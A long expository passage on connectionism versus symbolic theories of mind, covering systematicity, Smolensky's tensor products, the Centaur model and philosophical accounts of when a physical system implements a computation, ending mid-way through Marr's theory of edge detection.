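Some of the trouble came from how the network encoded words. It recorded which triples of sounds a word contained but not the order of the triples. In the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same triples, so the network could not tell them apart. It could also learn to reverse all words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy them, although no human language forms words by reversal.

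Pinker and Prince's most damaging point was that the dip in performance came just when the proportion of regular verbs in the training jumped from 20 to about 80 per cent. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the jump as a rough imitation of a child's sudden growth in vocabulary. Pinker and Prince checked transcripts of four children and found that the proportion of regular verbs they used stayed near 50 per cent, with no consistent rise before errors such as "goed" appeared. They also sketched a simple learner that forms candidate rules, strengthens a rule each time it meets an example, and lets the rules compete, and this learner also overgeneralises for a while. The dip therefore can't show that children learn with a network rather than with rules, because either kind of learner can produce it.

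The honeycomb comparison doesn't settle the matter either. A child could follow a rule as the unary adder does, without having it stated anywhere in the head. But the network had nothing that stood for a verb stem regardless of its sound. A rule that adds the regular ending to any stem automatically covers "jump". The network had learned only what to do with particular combinations of sounds, and "jump" seems to have had too little in common with the verbs it was trained on.

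Many of these faults belonged to one early design, and later networks that take in and produce a word's sounds in order avoid several of them. The argument then moved to evidence about people. McClelland and Patterson set out the competing predictions in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. If Pinker is right about a separate rule system, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule system alone. A network account predicts the opposite in each case. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after twenty-five years, thought it unclear who had won but said that researchers now pay much more attention to the statistical structure of language.

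### Replacing symbols or implementing them

A computer that is proving theorems is manipulating symbols, even though nobody can point to a rule of logic in its circuit diagram. The same could be true of a neural network. Pinker and Prince therefore distinguished several claims a connectionist might be making.

An implementational connectionist thinks networks carry out the basic steps of a symbolic program. On this view, the program exactly describes what the mind does, and the network explains how the brain does it. An eliminative connectionist thinks there is no such program, and that talk of symbols and rules is at best a convenient approximation. On an intermediate view, networks might use something like symbols, but different ones from those linguists and logicians would have proposed. Pinker and Prince place the past-tense model mostly in this intermediate position, because its triples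 of sound features amount to an unorthodox theory of how the mind represents words.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that only implementational connectionism has a future. Their argument depends on the systematicity of thought. *Systematicity redux* states it as a dilemma. If a network theory can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of how the mind is organised. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to one. To escape the dilemma, connectionists need to explain systematicity without relying on classical symbols.

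A network could have one unit for each of the four sentences that JOHN, MARY and LOVES can form. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a similar example to point out that such a network would behave correctly. But like a machine table with a separate state for each thought, it would not explain why no mind has only three of the four thoughts.

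Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that connectionists do without structured representations, since several had already built networks that use them. Aizawa replied differently, arguing that having symbols that combine is not enough to make a system systematic. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts his example of a Turing machine with symbols for John, Mary and Jane, and for loving, hating and fearing. The machine's table can still restrict it to writing "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John".

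Aizawa is right about this, and his point weakens the dilemma, because the classical theory also needs an extra assumption. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that the assumption is natural, since a grammar that puts any name in either place is simpler than one with special restrictions. A symbol system is therefore systematic by default, while a network has to be specially arranged to be systematic. This seems a fair account of the difference, but it turns the argument from a proof that networks can't explain systematicity into a comparison of which theory explains more with fewer assumptions.

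### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity needs explaining and looked for a way to give patterns of activation a structure of their own.

Suppose that two units represent a person, with the pattern (1, 2) for JOHN and (3, 1) for MARY. Adding the patterns gives (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so it loses the information about who loves whom. Smolensky's solution was to give each role a pattern as well. Let the agent, the one who loves, be (1, 1), and let the patient, the one who is loved, be (1, −1). To bind a person to a role, multiply each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. Mathematicians call the result a tensor product. Two numbers times two numbers gives four, so the sentence needs four units. The pattern for the whole sentence is the sum of its bindings. (LOVES would need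 a third role and longer patterns, so this example leaves it out.)

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOHN as agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MARY as patient | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves Mary** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| MARY as agent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| JOHN as patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences now have different patterns. To find out who the agent is in "John loves Mary", multiply each pair of units by the agent's pattern, add, and divide by 2:

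(4 × 1 + (−2) × 1) / 2 = 1

(3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is JOHN. With the patient's pattern (1, −1), the same procedure gives (3, 1), which is MARY. The procedure works because the two role patterns are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0), so the patient contributes nothing to the result for the agent. The division by 2 corrects for the length of the role patterns.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this is not real constituent structure. When someone writes JOHN LOVES MARY on a Turing machine's tape, JOHN is physically there and can affect what the machine does next. In Smolensky's network, only the pattern (4, −2, 3, 1) is physically there. Neither (1, 2) nor (1, 1, 2, 2) occurs in it, so neither can cause anything. One can also break up the same pattern using the role patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives the fillers (4, 3) and (−2, 1), neither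 of which represents John or Mary.

This objection seems too strong. Two more units, each with a weight of ½ from the relevant pair, would compute (1, 2) from the sentence in one step, and the rest of the network could then respond to the fact that John is the agent. The pattern could in principle be divided up in other ways, but these connections use only one of them. So who loves whom can affect what the network does, even though the network contains no separate symbol for John until it extracts one.

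Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a theory has to explain why minds are bound to have systematicity, not just show that a network can have it. They have a better case here. Smolensky chose the same pattern for JOHN in both roles and put the roles at right angles, but a network could equally use four unrelated patterns for the four sentences. His proposal explains systematicity only if evolution or learning would lead a brain to something like his scheme. Other connectionists designed networks with the same aim, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

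### Can training make a network systematic?

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* in 2023 that training could do what Smolensky had done by design. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, to interpret made-up languages. In one language, "dax" and "fep" might each stand for a disc of a certain colour, and "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous disc three times". The network saw a few examples and had to give the meaning of a new string. Because each language assigned meanings differently, it couldn't succeed by memorising what "dax" meant.

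In the main test, one colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, and the network then had to combine it with words like "blicket". People can do this without special training. Lake and Baroni described one version of their network as perfectly systematic and concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. The large language model GPT-4, by contrast, got 58 per cent right on their task.

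Goodale and Mascarenhas reran that version with Lake and Baroni's examples but 100 new, randomly generated test strings. They tried each string with every pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 of the strings, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25. Accuracy also depended on which colour they held back, although it should not have. On one string, accuracy was 62 per cent when the held-back colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. Changing the order of the examples raised both figures, but a gap remained.

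The network had even more trouble with new rules. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or one that left the disc as it was. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new versions without any rules that produced four discs. These versions couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training had included rules that produced three and five discs. People could almost certainly learn this, but Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test any people.

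These failures count heavily against Lake and Baroni's claim, but they are weak evidence about much larger networks with broader training. GPT-4's score is also a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. Some evidence suggests that large networks learn differently from people. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites the finding that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. A person who learned that the capital of France is Paris could normally say what Paris is the capital of. But this finding concerns what models retain from training, and a model may have no difficulty when the statement is in its prompt.

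*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) describes an experiment that trained small transformers to make their internal pattern for a phrase depend in a regular way on their patterns for its parts, much as in Smolensky's scheme. Training penalized departures from this regularity, and the networks then handled new combinations better (p = 0.023), at least when the training data contained errors. The result suggests that structure inside the network helps to produce systematic behaviour, as both Smolensky and Fodor would have expected, and that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce as much of that structure as would be useful.

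Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could behave systematically, since they thought the brain was one that did. Even a network that never made a mistake would therefore not show that networks are an alternative to symbols. Researchers would have to look inside it to find out whether it implemented a symbol system or got the same results some other way. Connectionists would have their alternative only in the second case.

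### Centaur as a model of human thought

Psychologists have also begun to use large networks directly as models of people. The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made more than ten million choices. The experiments included gambling tasks, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories. The extra training left the original weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the model's size.

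Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. It predicted each participant's next choice from what they had seen and done so far. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the participant's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Average score | Equivalent probability for the actual choice |
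|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Existing cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. It also did well on experiments that differed from those it was trained on. In a familiar decision task with a new story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur scored 0.51 and a cognitive model scored 0.61, where lower is better. In another experiment, people chose among three options in a task Centaur had been trained on with only two, and the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. When Centaur played one of the gambling games by itself, with its own earlier choices as input, it earned about as many points as people did and explored the options about as much.

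Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on shortcuts. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the instructions, leaving only what the participant saw and did. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, and it did so again when the instructions were replaced with an order to always choose J. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still predicted better on two of the four. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* had earlier reported a similar result with less drastic changes. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and that much of its success comes from statistical patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

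Their last test is the most convincing. If a model can predict your choices in a gardening game without being told that there is a garden, its success is poor evidence that it reasons about gardens as you do. The test with the false instruction shows less than it appears to. Centaur had to predict what a participant did, and the record showed that the participant was not always choosing J. A sensible person with the same task would also have ignored the instruction. Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the full text, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. They say that their results don't show that the general approach is mistaken.

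Other critics argue that predicting people's choices doesn't amount to explaining them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people choose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one could get the same score if researchers compare only their outputs. It accuses Centaur's supporters of assuming functionalism without defending it. But functionalism in the usual sense wouldn't be enough to support their conclusion, because it also requires the right relations among inner states. A test that only compares choices is closer to behaviourism.

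The critics are right that predicting someone's choices doesn't show that a model reaches them in the same way. Psychologists had the same problem with reaction times in the 1970s, when they found that models of serial and parallel search predicted the same straight line. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's internal activity became more closely related to human brain activity after the extra training, although they had not trained it on any brain data. This is relevant evidence, but two systems can have related patterns of activity and still carry out different steps.

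Centaur could be useful to psychologists even if it works nothing like a person. If it predicts choices that the best cognitive model gets wrong, people's behaviour contains some regularity that the cognitive model doesn't capture. Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur this way, as a guide to better theories. Liu and Ding's results are a reason to check first whether the regularity is related to the task or is only a habit, such as pressing the same key twice.

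## When does a physical system, such as a brain, carry out a computation?

Whether a neural network implements a symbol system depends on what implementing one involves. A Turing machine's table is only a list of rules, so something about a piece of metal or tissue has to make it true that it follows those rules and not others. Most people would say that a calculator adds and a rock doesn't, but it is hard to define computation in a way that includes the calculator and excludes the rock.

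### The simple mapping account

Putnam's papers of the 1960s contain the simplest answer, which philosophers now call the simple mapping account. It requires only that we can match the system's physical states with computational states so that the physical states follow the computation's rules. If the rules take state s₁ to state s₂, a system in any physical state matched with s₁ must go on to one matched with s₂. Many physical states can match the same computational state, as when a chip treats a whole range of voltages as a 1.

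The account sets no limit on which physical states we may group together. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam used this freedom to argue against his own theory of mental states. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it in detail.

Consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute. In those seven minutes, the automaton goes through the sequence ABABABA. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Let s₁ be the set of states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on.

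| Minute beginning | Rock's states | Group | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | b | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | a | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | b | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | a | A |

The rock is in state a when it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b when it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Whenever it is in a it goes on to b, and whenever it is in b it goes on to a, so on the simple mapping account it implements the automaton. The same rock also implements an automaton that cycles through three states, if we group s₁, s₄ and s₇ as the first state, s₂ and s₅ as the second, and s₃ and s₆ as the third. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton without inputs. If implementing the right one were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

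The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss had earlier suggested that the microscopic events in a pail of water might, by chance, briefly match a human's program. John Searle argued in 1990 that under the right interpretation his wall was running WordStar, a word-processing program. He concluded, more generally than Putnam, that a physical system computes only relative to an observer who interprets it as computing. Some critics of machine consciousness now rely on the same idea.

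If Putnam or Searle is right, "the mind computes" is true but trivial, because walls compute too. Psychologists also couldn't be right or wrong about which computation the mind performs. For example, there would be no fact about whether Sternberg's students searched their memories one digit at a time or all at once, since someone could interpret their brains either way.

The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Putnam's groups are made up after the fact. We had to know that the automaton would go through ABABABA before we could draw up the table above, so nobody could use the rock to find out what the automaton does next. This objection seems fair, but it leaves open what the rock is missing.

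### What the rock would have done

One might also object that s₁ and s₃ have nothing in common apart from their place in Putnam's table. Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that the states in a group must be physically similar. Chalmers doubts that anyone can distinguish natural groups from unnatural ones objectively enough, and looks for a different mistake in Putnam's argument.

He argues that the rules of an automaton specify what would happen in each state, however the system came to be in it. Putnam's table records only what did happen. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have gone from s₃ into a state that belongs to neither group. An automaton may also have rules that a particular run never uses. If it has the rules C → D and D → A as well as A → B and B → A, nothing in the rock corresponds to C or D.

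In Chalmers's terms, the rock reproduces a trace of the automaton, not the automaton itself. For example, we could match the unary adder's fourteen moves in adding two and three with fourteen successive changes in a rock. But the adder's rules also determine what it would do with four and one, and there is no way to give the rock that sum.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam can recover most of his result. Suppose a system contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that can be set to any of many positions and stays there. A mark on a rock could serve as a dial, and Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably contain something that could serve as a clock. We can then label each combination of clock state and dial position with a state of the four-state automaton.

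| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | D | A | B |

If the dial is at 1, the system goes through ABAB. If someone had set it to 2, the system would have gone through CDAB, as the rules require. Disturbances don't affect the clock, so the transitions are also reliable. With enough dial positions and a clock that never runs out, the method works for every finite automaton without inputs.

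Chalmers responds that such automata are far too simple to describe a mind. Without inputs, each state has only one possible successor, so from any starting state the automaton follows a single path that ends in a cycle. A wind-up toy could go through the same series of states as a person, but only the person would have done something different if the world had been different.

### Inputs and the prime tester

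If an automaton has inputs, each of its states can have several successors. Putnam accepted that a rock doesn't implement every automaton of this kind, since it doesn't produce the right outputs. But he claimed that anything with a given relation between inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same relation. If so, functionalism is no better than behaviourism, because what happens between input and output makes no difference.

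Putnam's method of grouping states matches the inputs that the system actually received, but gives no reason to think that the system would have gone into the right state if it had received others. A clock gives even less reason to think so, because it advances in the same way whatever the input.

Putnam's argument works better for a system with a memory. Suppose the system records all its inputs, so that every possible series of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can then label each of these physical states with the state the automaton would be in after the same inputs. If the system also has a dial to cover any states left over, the labels satisfy every rule, including the rules for inputs the system never received.

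Chalmers illustrates this with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other tests whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a list of inputs to the simple machine, it implements the prime tester, although it never tests whether a number is prime. Similarly, two people who behaved alike in all circumstances would implement the same automata if each carried a dial and a video camera recording everything they saw and heard. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, but accepts that it follows if we describe minds as automata of this kind.

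### States with independent parts

The trick with the list works because the states of a finite automaton have no parts. We can attach the label "halfway through testing 91" to any physical state we like, since the label doesn't imply that one part of the system stores the number 91 and another part stores the divisor. Chalmers therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. Its state is a list of components, each with a finite number of possible values:

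[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

For example, the components could be the squares of a Turing machine's tape and the state of its head. Inputs and outputs can also have several components. A rule gives the output and the new value of every component for each combination of old values and inputs.

According to Chalmers, a physical system implements a CSA if we can divide it into separate regions, one for each component, and match each region's physical states with its component's values. For every rule of the CSA, being in the matching physical states and receiving the matching inputs must reliably cause the system to enter the matching new states and produce the matching output.

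A tiny CSA shows how much harder this is to satisfy. It has two components, X and Y, which can each be 0 or 1, and they swap values at every step. Suppose we try to implement X with a clock in one region. The clock is in state 5, which we have labelled X = 0, and will move next to state 6. We must label state 6 as X = 0 if Y is 0, and as X = 1 if Y is 1. But the clock moves to state 6 either way, so neither label is always right. The region for X therefore has to respond to the region for Y.

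Rigging a system to count as carrying out a computation would require every region to record the previous states of all the regions. With three regions, each record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after a hundred steps. Chalmers points out that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe, and that one rigged to implement a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) complex enough to describe a brain would reach this size even faster.

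*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) also estimates how unlikely a system is to implement a complex CSA by accident. A CSA with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and an implementation must get the transition from every state right. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states will do so is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ multiplied by itself 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times. This estimate is less decisive than it looks, because Putnam can choose the most favourable labels from an enormous number of possibilities. The argument about growing records is more convincing, because it applies to anyone who tries to choose labels without finding real interaction between the parts.

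Chalmers admits that his definition is imperfect. The impossibly large systems would still count as implementations, though intuitively they shouldn't, and he suspects that the definition needs a further condition on how the transitions come about. The requirement that regions be separate may also be too strict, since an ordinary computer can move a stored value from one part of its memory to another during a calculation.

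### Are combinatorial-state automata the right model?

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects that CSAs don't represent algorithms clearly, because they can do any computation in a single step. The unary adder takes fourteen moves to get from 11+111 to 11111, but a CSA could have a rule that replaces the whole row of symbols at once. This matters to computationalists who want to know the mind's algorithms as well as its functions. Chalmers can reply that we may require each component to depend only on a few neighbouring ones, as the squares of a Turing machine's tape do. That seems right, but then much of the description of the algorithm comes from the restriction. Brown also argues that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like Putnam's, though Chalmers had thought they would avoid these.

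Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, agrees with Chalmers that implementation is a matter of causal structure, but thinks that combinatorial state automata (CSAs) leave out too much of it. For example, a Turing machine made of steel and rubber might replace T with F and F with T, but have a head so worn that it tears the paper tape. A CSA description of the machine leaves out the wear, so it can't be used to predict the tear. It also leaves out how long each step takes. Miłkowski thinks these omissions are serious, because psychologists use brain damage and reaction times to find out which computations people perform.

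Chalmers could accept all this and say that such facts are evidence about which computation a brain implements, but not part of what implementing a computation is. Miłkowski's point about analog computation is harder to answer. Chalmers holds that a digital CSA can approximate any continuous process as closely as we like. But a digital simulation of an analog computer works differently from the analog computer, and a theory of implementation should distinguish them, especially if some of the brain's computation is analog.

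Egan (2012) goes further and argues that the models cognitive scientists propose typically don't satisfy Chalmers's definition. In Egan's view, implementations like Putnam's aren't a problem anyway, because a computation explains a mental capacity only if we also consider what the person uses it for, and the rock's ABABABA has no such use.

Bishop (2002) objects in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that transitions which never happen can't affect what a system experiences. Even if this is right, those transitions could still affect what the system computes.

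### A warm rock as a NOT gate

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps compare the main accounts of implementation. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if we feed its output back in as its next input, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The morning sun warms a rock from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock's temperatures give the same sequence.

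| Account | Is the rock a NOT gate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes | Its temperatures match 0, 1, 0, 1. |
| Counterfactual | No | At temperature T in the evening, it might cool instead. |
| Causal | No | The sun causes the change, not the rock's being at T. |
| Mechanistic | No | The rock's parts have no function of computing anything. |
| Robust mapping | No | Each temperature reveals more than a 0 or a 1 does. |

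A philosopher who thinks that only representations can be computed over would add that the rock's temperatures don't represent anything.

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of the digestive system do. One of the mechanism's functions must be to process something, such as strings of digits or continuous quantities, according to a rule. The rule depends only on certain differences within what is processed, such as the difference between a high and a low voltage, so the same computation can occur in different materials. Rocks and planetary systems don't compute on this account, because their parts aren't organised to perform functions. Stomachs have functions, but processing things according to such a rule isn't one of them.

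Miłkowski, who defends a similar view, excludes Putnam's groups by requiring that we be able to identify a mechanism's parts and states at a lower level without already knowing what they are supposed to compute. An engineer can find the transistors in a chip this way, but a physicist studying the rock would have no reason to group s₁ and s₃.

The mechanistic account also explains miscomputation. Suppose someone builds the unary adder and it jams before erasing the last stroke, so that it turns 11+111 into six strokes. On a purely causal account, the machine has correctly computed a different function, perhaps adding the two numbers and then one more. On the mechanistic account, it has miscomputed, because its function was to add. People make mistakes in arithmetic too, so a computational theory of mind needs this distinction. But it also needs a theory of what gives something a function.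 A calculator gets its function from its designers, but brains have no designer, so their functions must come from something else, such as natural selection. Philosophers disagree about the details.

Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose another test in their book on the "robust mapping account," *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). They require that every value of the computation's variables match some physical state and that physical transitions correspond to computational ones. Each physical state must also carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it matches. The rock fails this last requirement. If you know only that the NOT gate's state is 0, you can tell that 1 comes next but not how many steps have passed, whereas you can also tell from the rock's temperature, T+2, that this is the second 0.

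Anderson and Piccinini can still count a laptop as computing because the parts that we match with the computation's variables don't include its battery. The battery runs down as the laptop works, so it also shows how long the computation has been going on. But the voltages that stand for 0 and 1 return to the same ranges again and again, unlike anything in the rock.

In a largely admiring review of Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) reports that they use the same test against an argument based on Chalmers's treatment of finite automata. The clock and dial do seem to fail it, since we can infer from "clock at 3, dial at 1" that the system has already taken two steps, but we can't infer this from the label A. Anderson and Piccinini call a description weak if it passes every test except this one, robust if it passes this one too, and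 strong if an agent can also use the system to compute. Electronic digital computers meet the conditions for a strong description.

Kersten asks whether the new account makes Piccinini's mechanistic account obsolete, and how it applies to the models that psychologists and neuroscientists use. The two accounts seem to serve different purposes. Robust mapping excludes arbitrary groups of states, but we still need functions to determine when a machine has made a mistake. The second question is harder, because it isn't obvious how researchers could check the information requirement in a brain, where they don't know in advance which physical differences matter.

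### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an account of implementation that makes Chalmers's idea of matching causal structure more precise. It draws on research on artificial neural networks, where researchers can observe and change every unit. The paper describes both the computation and the physical system as sets of variables, with rules for how some depend on others. The system implements the computation if changing the system's variables always has the same effect, after translation, as changing the corresponding variables in the computation.

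Suppose that you see two pairs of pictures and have to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A simple circuit for this task has a variable B₁ that is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, a variable B₂ that does the same for the second pair, and an output that is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂. Geiger and colleagues show how a small neural network can implement this circuit. If the first two inputs are x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, two of the network's units compute

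h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are 0 if the inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. Together they play the role of B₁. Another two units play the role of B₂, and later units compare the results.

We can test this by intervening. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, 0, only the second pair matches, so the network answers "no". We then run it again with the same inputs, but replace the values of h₁ and h₂ with the ones they would have if the first pair were 1, 1. In the circuit, this corresponds to changing B₁ from 0 to 1, which changes the answer to "yes". If the network carries out the same computation as the circuit, its answer must also change. Putnam's rock has nothing that would pass such a test, because we have no reason to think that putting it into s₄ early would make it continue from there.

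Training rarely produces such tidy pairs of units. As in Smolensky's tensor products, each piece of information is usually spread across many units, which also carry other pieces. Geiger and colleagues therefore let us redescribe the network before grouping its variables, as long as the redescription loses no information. In an earlier experiment, Geiger and others trained a network on the task with two pairs. They couldn't find the circuit by grouping individual units, but they found it after a rotation, which replaces the units' values with weighted sums of them.

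### Putnam's problem returns

The account needs a rule for which redescriptions we may use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we may use any redescription that loses no information, every neural network implements every algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's variables and that the network loses no information about the input as it processes it. The result closely resembles Putnam's claim that any system implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs.

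Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments with language models. In one task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm they tested first works out the order in which the names occur and then picks the right one. They trained complicated, non-linear redescriptions to find this algorithm in models with random weights. In 100 per cent of cases, interventions on these untrained models had the effect that the algorithm predicted. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and similar linear maps, the match came close to perfect only once the model had finished its training.

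A model with random weights has no information about who gave what to whom, so the trained redescription must be supplying it. Copeland's complaint about the rock applies here too. The complaint has limits, though, because in another experiment even the non-linear redescriptions achieved only about a 50% match with an algorithm that copied its first input. The theorem guarantees that a suitable redescription exists, but researchers may not be able to find it.

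One remedy is to allow only linear redescriptions, which are so simple that the network must do most of the computation. But networks and brains may not store everything linearly. Researchers have already found small networks that store sequences non-linearly, and a linear-only rule would miss what those networks do.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the liberal definition of implementation but hold explanations to a strict standard. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child's brain implements the circuit with B₁ and B₂. The explanation is good if it also predicts what the child will do with arrows that point up or down. A contrived redescription that fits only the shapes and faces gives us no basis for predicting what the child will do with the arrows.

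This is a sensible way to judge explanations, but if implementation is this easy, the claim that the brain implements a particular algorithm can be true without being very informative about the brain. Computationalists would have to make the stronger claim that the algorithm predicts what people do in new situations, or when part of the process changes. Cognitive scientists usually mean something like this already, so they may not object.

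### Does everything compute?

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes. On the limited version, every system computes something, while on the unlimited version, every system computes everything. Only the unlimited version threatens to make the computational theory of mind trivial. It would also undermine practical distinctions in computer science, since a rock would implement a fast algorithm just as well as a slow one.

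Chalmers accepts the limited version. Every physical system implements an automaton with a single state, and most implement one that alternates between two states. A desktop computer implements a word processor, a clock program and many simpler computations at the same time. We can choose which of these to describe, and to that extent Searle is right that the description depends on our interests. But our interests don't determine whether the computer is running the clock program, just as choosing to measure a table's height rather than its width doesn't change its height.

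Chalmers argues that the computational theory of mind is not empty, even if stomachs compute too. The computation a stomach implements isn't what makes it digest, he says, since a computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything. Computationalists claim that thinking is different, and that a system thinks because it implements certain computations. Chalmers's argument doesn't show that this claim is true.

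Critics of limited pancomputationalism also point out that we can model a brain as a grid of large cells or small ones, with long time steps or short ones, so the view implies that the brain performs all these computations at once. A computationalist can accept this and say that only some of the computations explain how people think. Piccinini avoids the problem with his mechanistic account, on which most of these models don't describe computations in the brain.

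Some physicists have proposed that the universe itself is a computer, perhaps a huge cellular automaton. There is little evidence for this, and even if it were true, it wouldn't help computationalists much, because brains would then be computers only in the sense that rocks and all other physical things are.

The useful question about a brain is which computations it carries out and which of those explain the person's behaviour. The best way to find out would be to change one part at a time and see whether the rest responds as it should if the brain is running a proposed algorithm. Researchers can do this with every unit of an artificial network but only crudely with living brains, so they have to combine such experiments with other evidence about neurons and behaviour.

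## How do computational descriptions relate to what neurons do?

Researchers can organise evidence about brains and behaviour by describing the same system at several levels, as David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in the 1970s. At the computational level, they describe what problem the system solves and why that problem matters. At the algorithmic level, they describe the representations and steps the system uses. At the implementational level, they identify the physical parts that carry out those steps. The name "computational level" can mislead, because an algorithm is also a computational description in the usual sense.

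### Marr's theory of edge detection

Marr and Ellen Hildreth used this scheme in 1980 to explain how people see edges. The eye receives an array of light intensities, from which the brain has to work out where objects begin and end. The boundary of an object usually produces a sharp change in intensity, while the lighting on a single surface tends to change gradually. A visual system can therefore find many of the boundaries by detecting sharp changes.

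Their algorithm first blurs the image slightly to remove specks. It then calculates the second derivative of the intensity, which measures how quickly the slope is changing, and finds the places where it changes sign. Marr called these places zero-crossings. In a single row of points, the second derivative at each point is roughly the sum of its two neighbours' intensities minus twice its own.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
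|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity at a sharp edge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Result | | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 | |
| Intensity with gradual shading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Result | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

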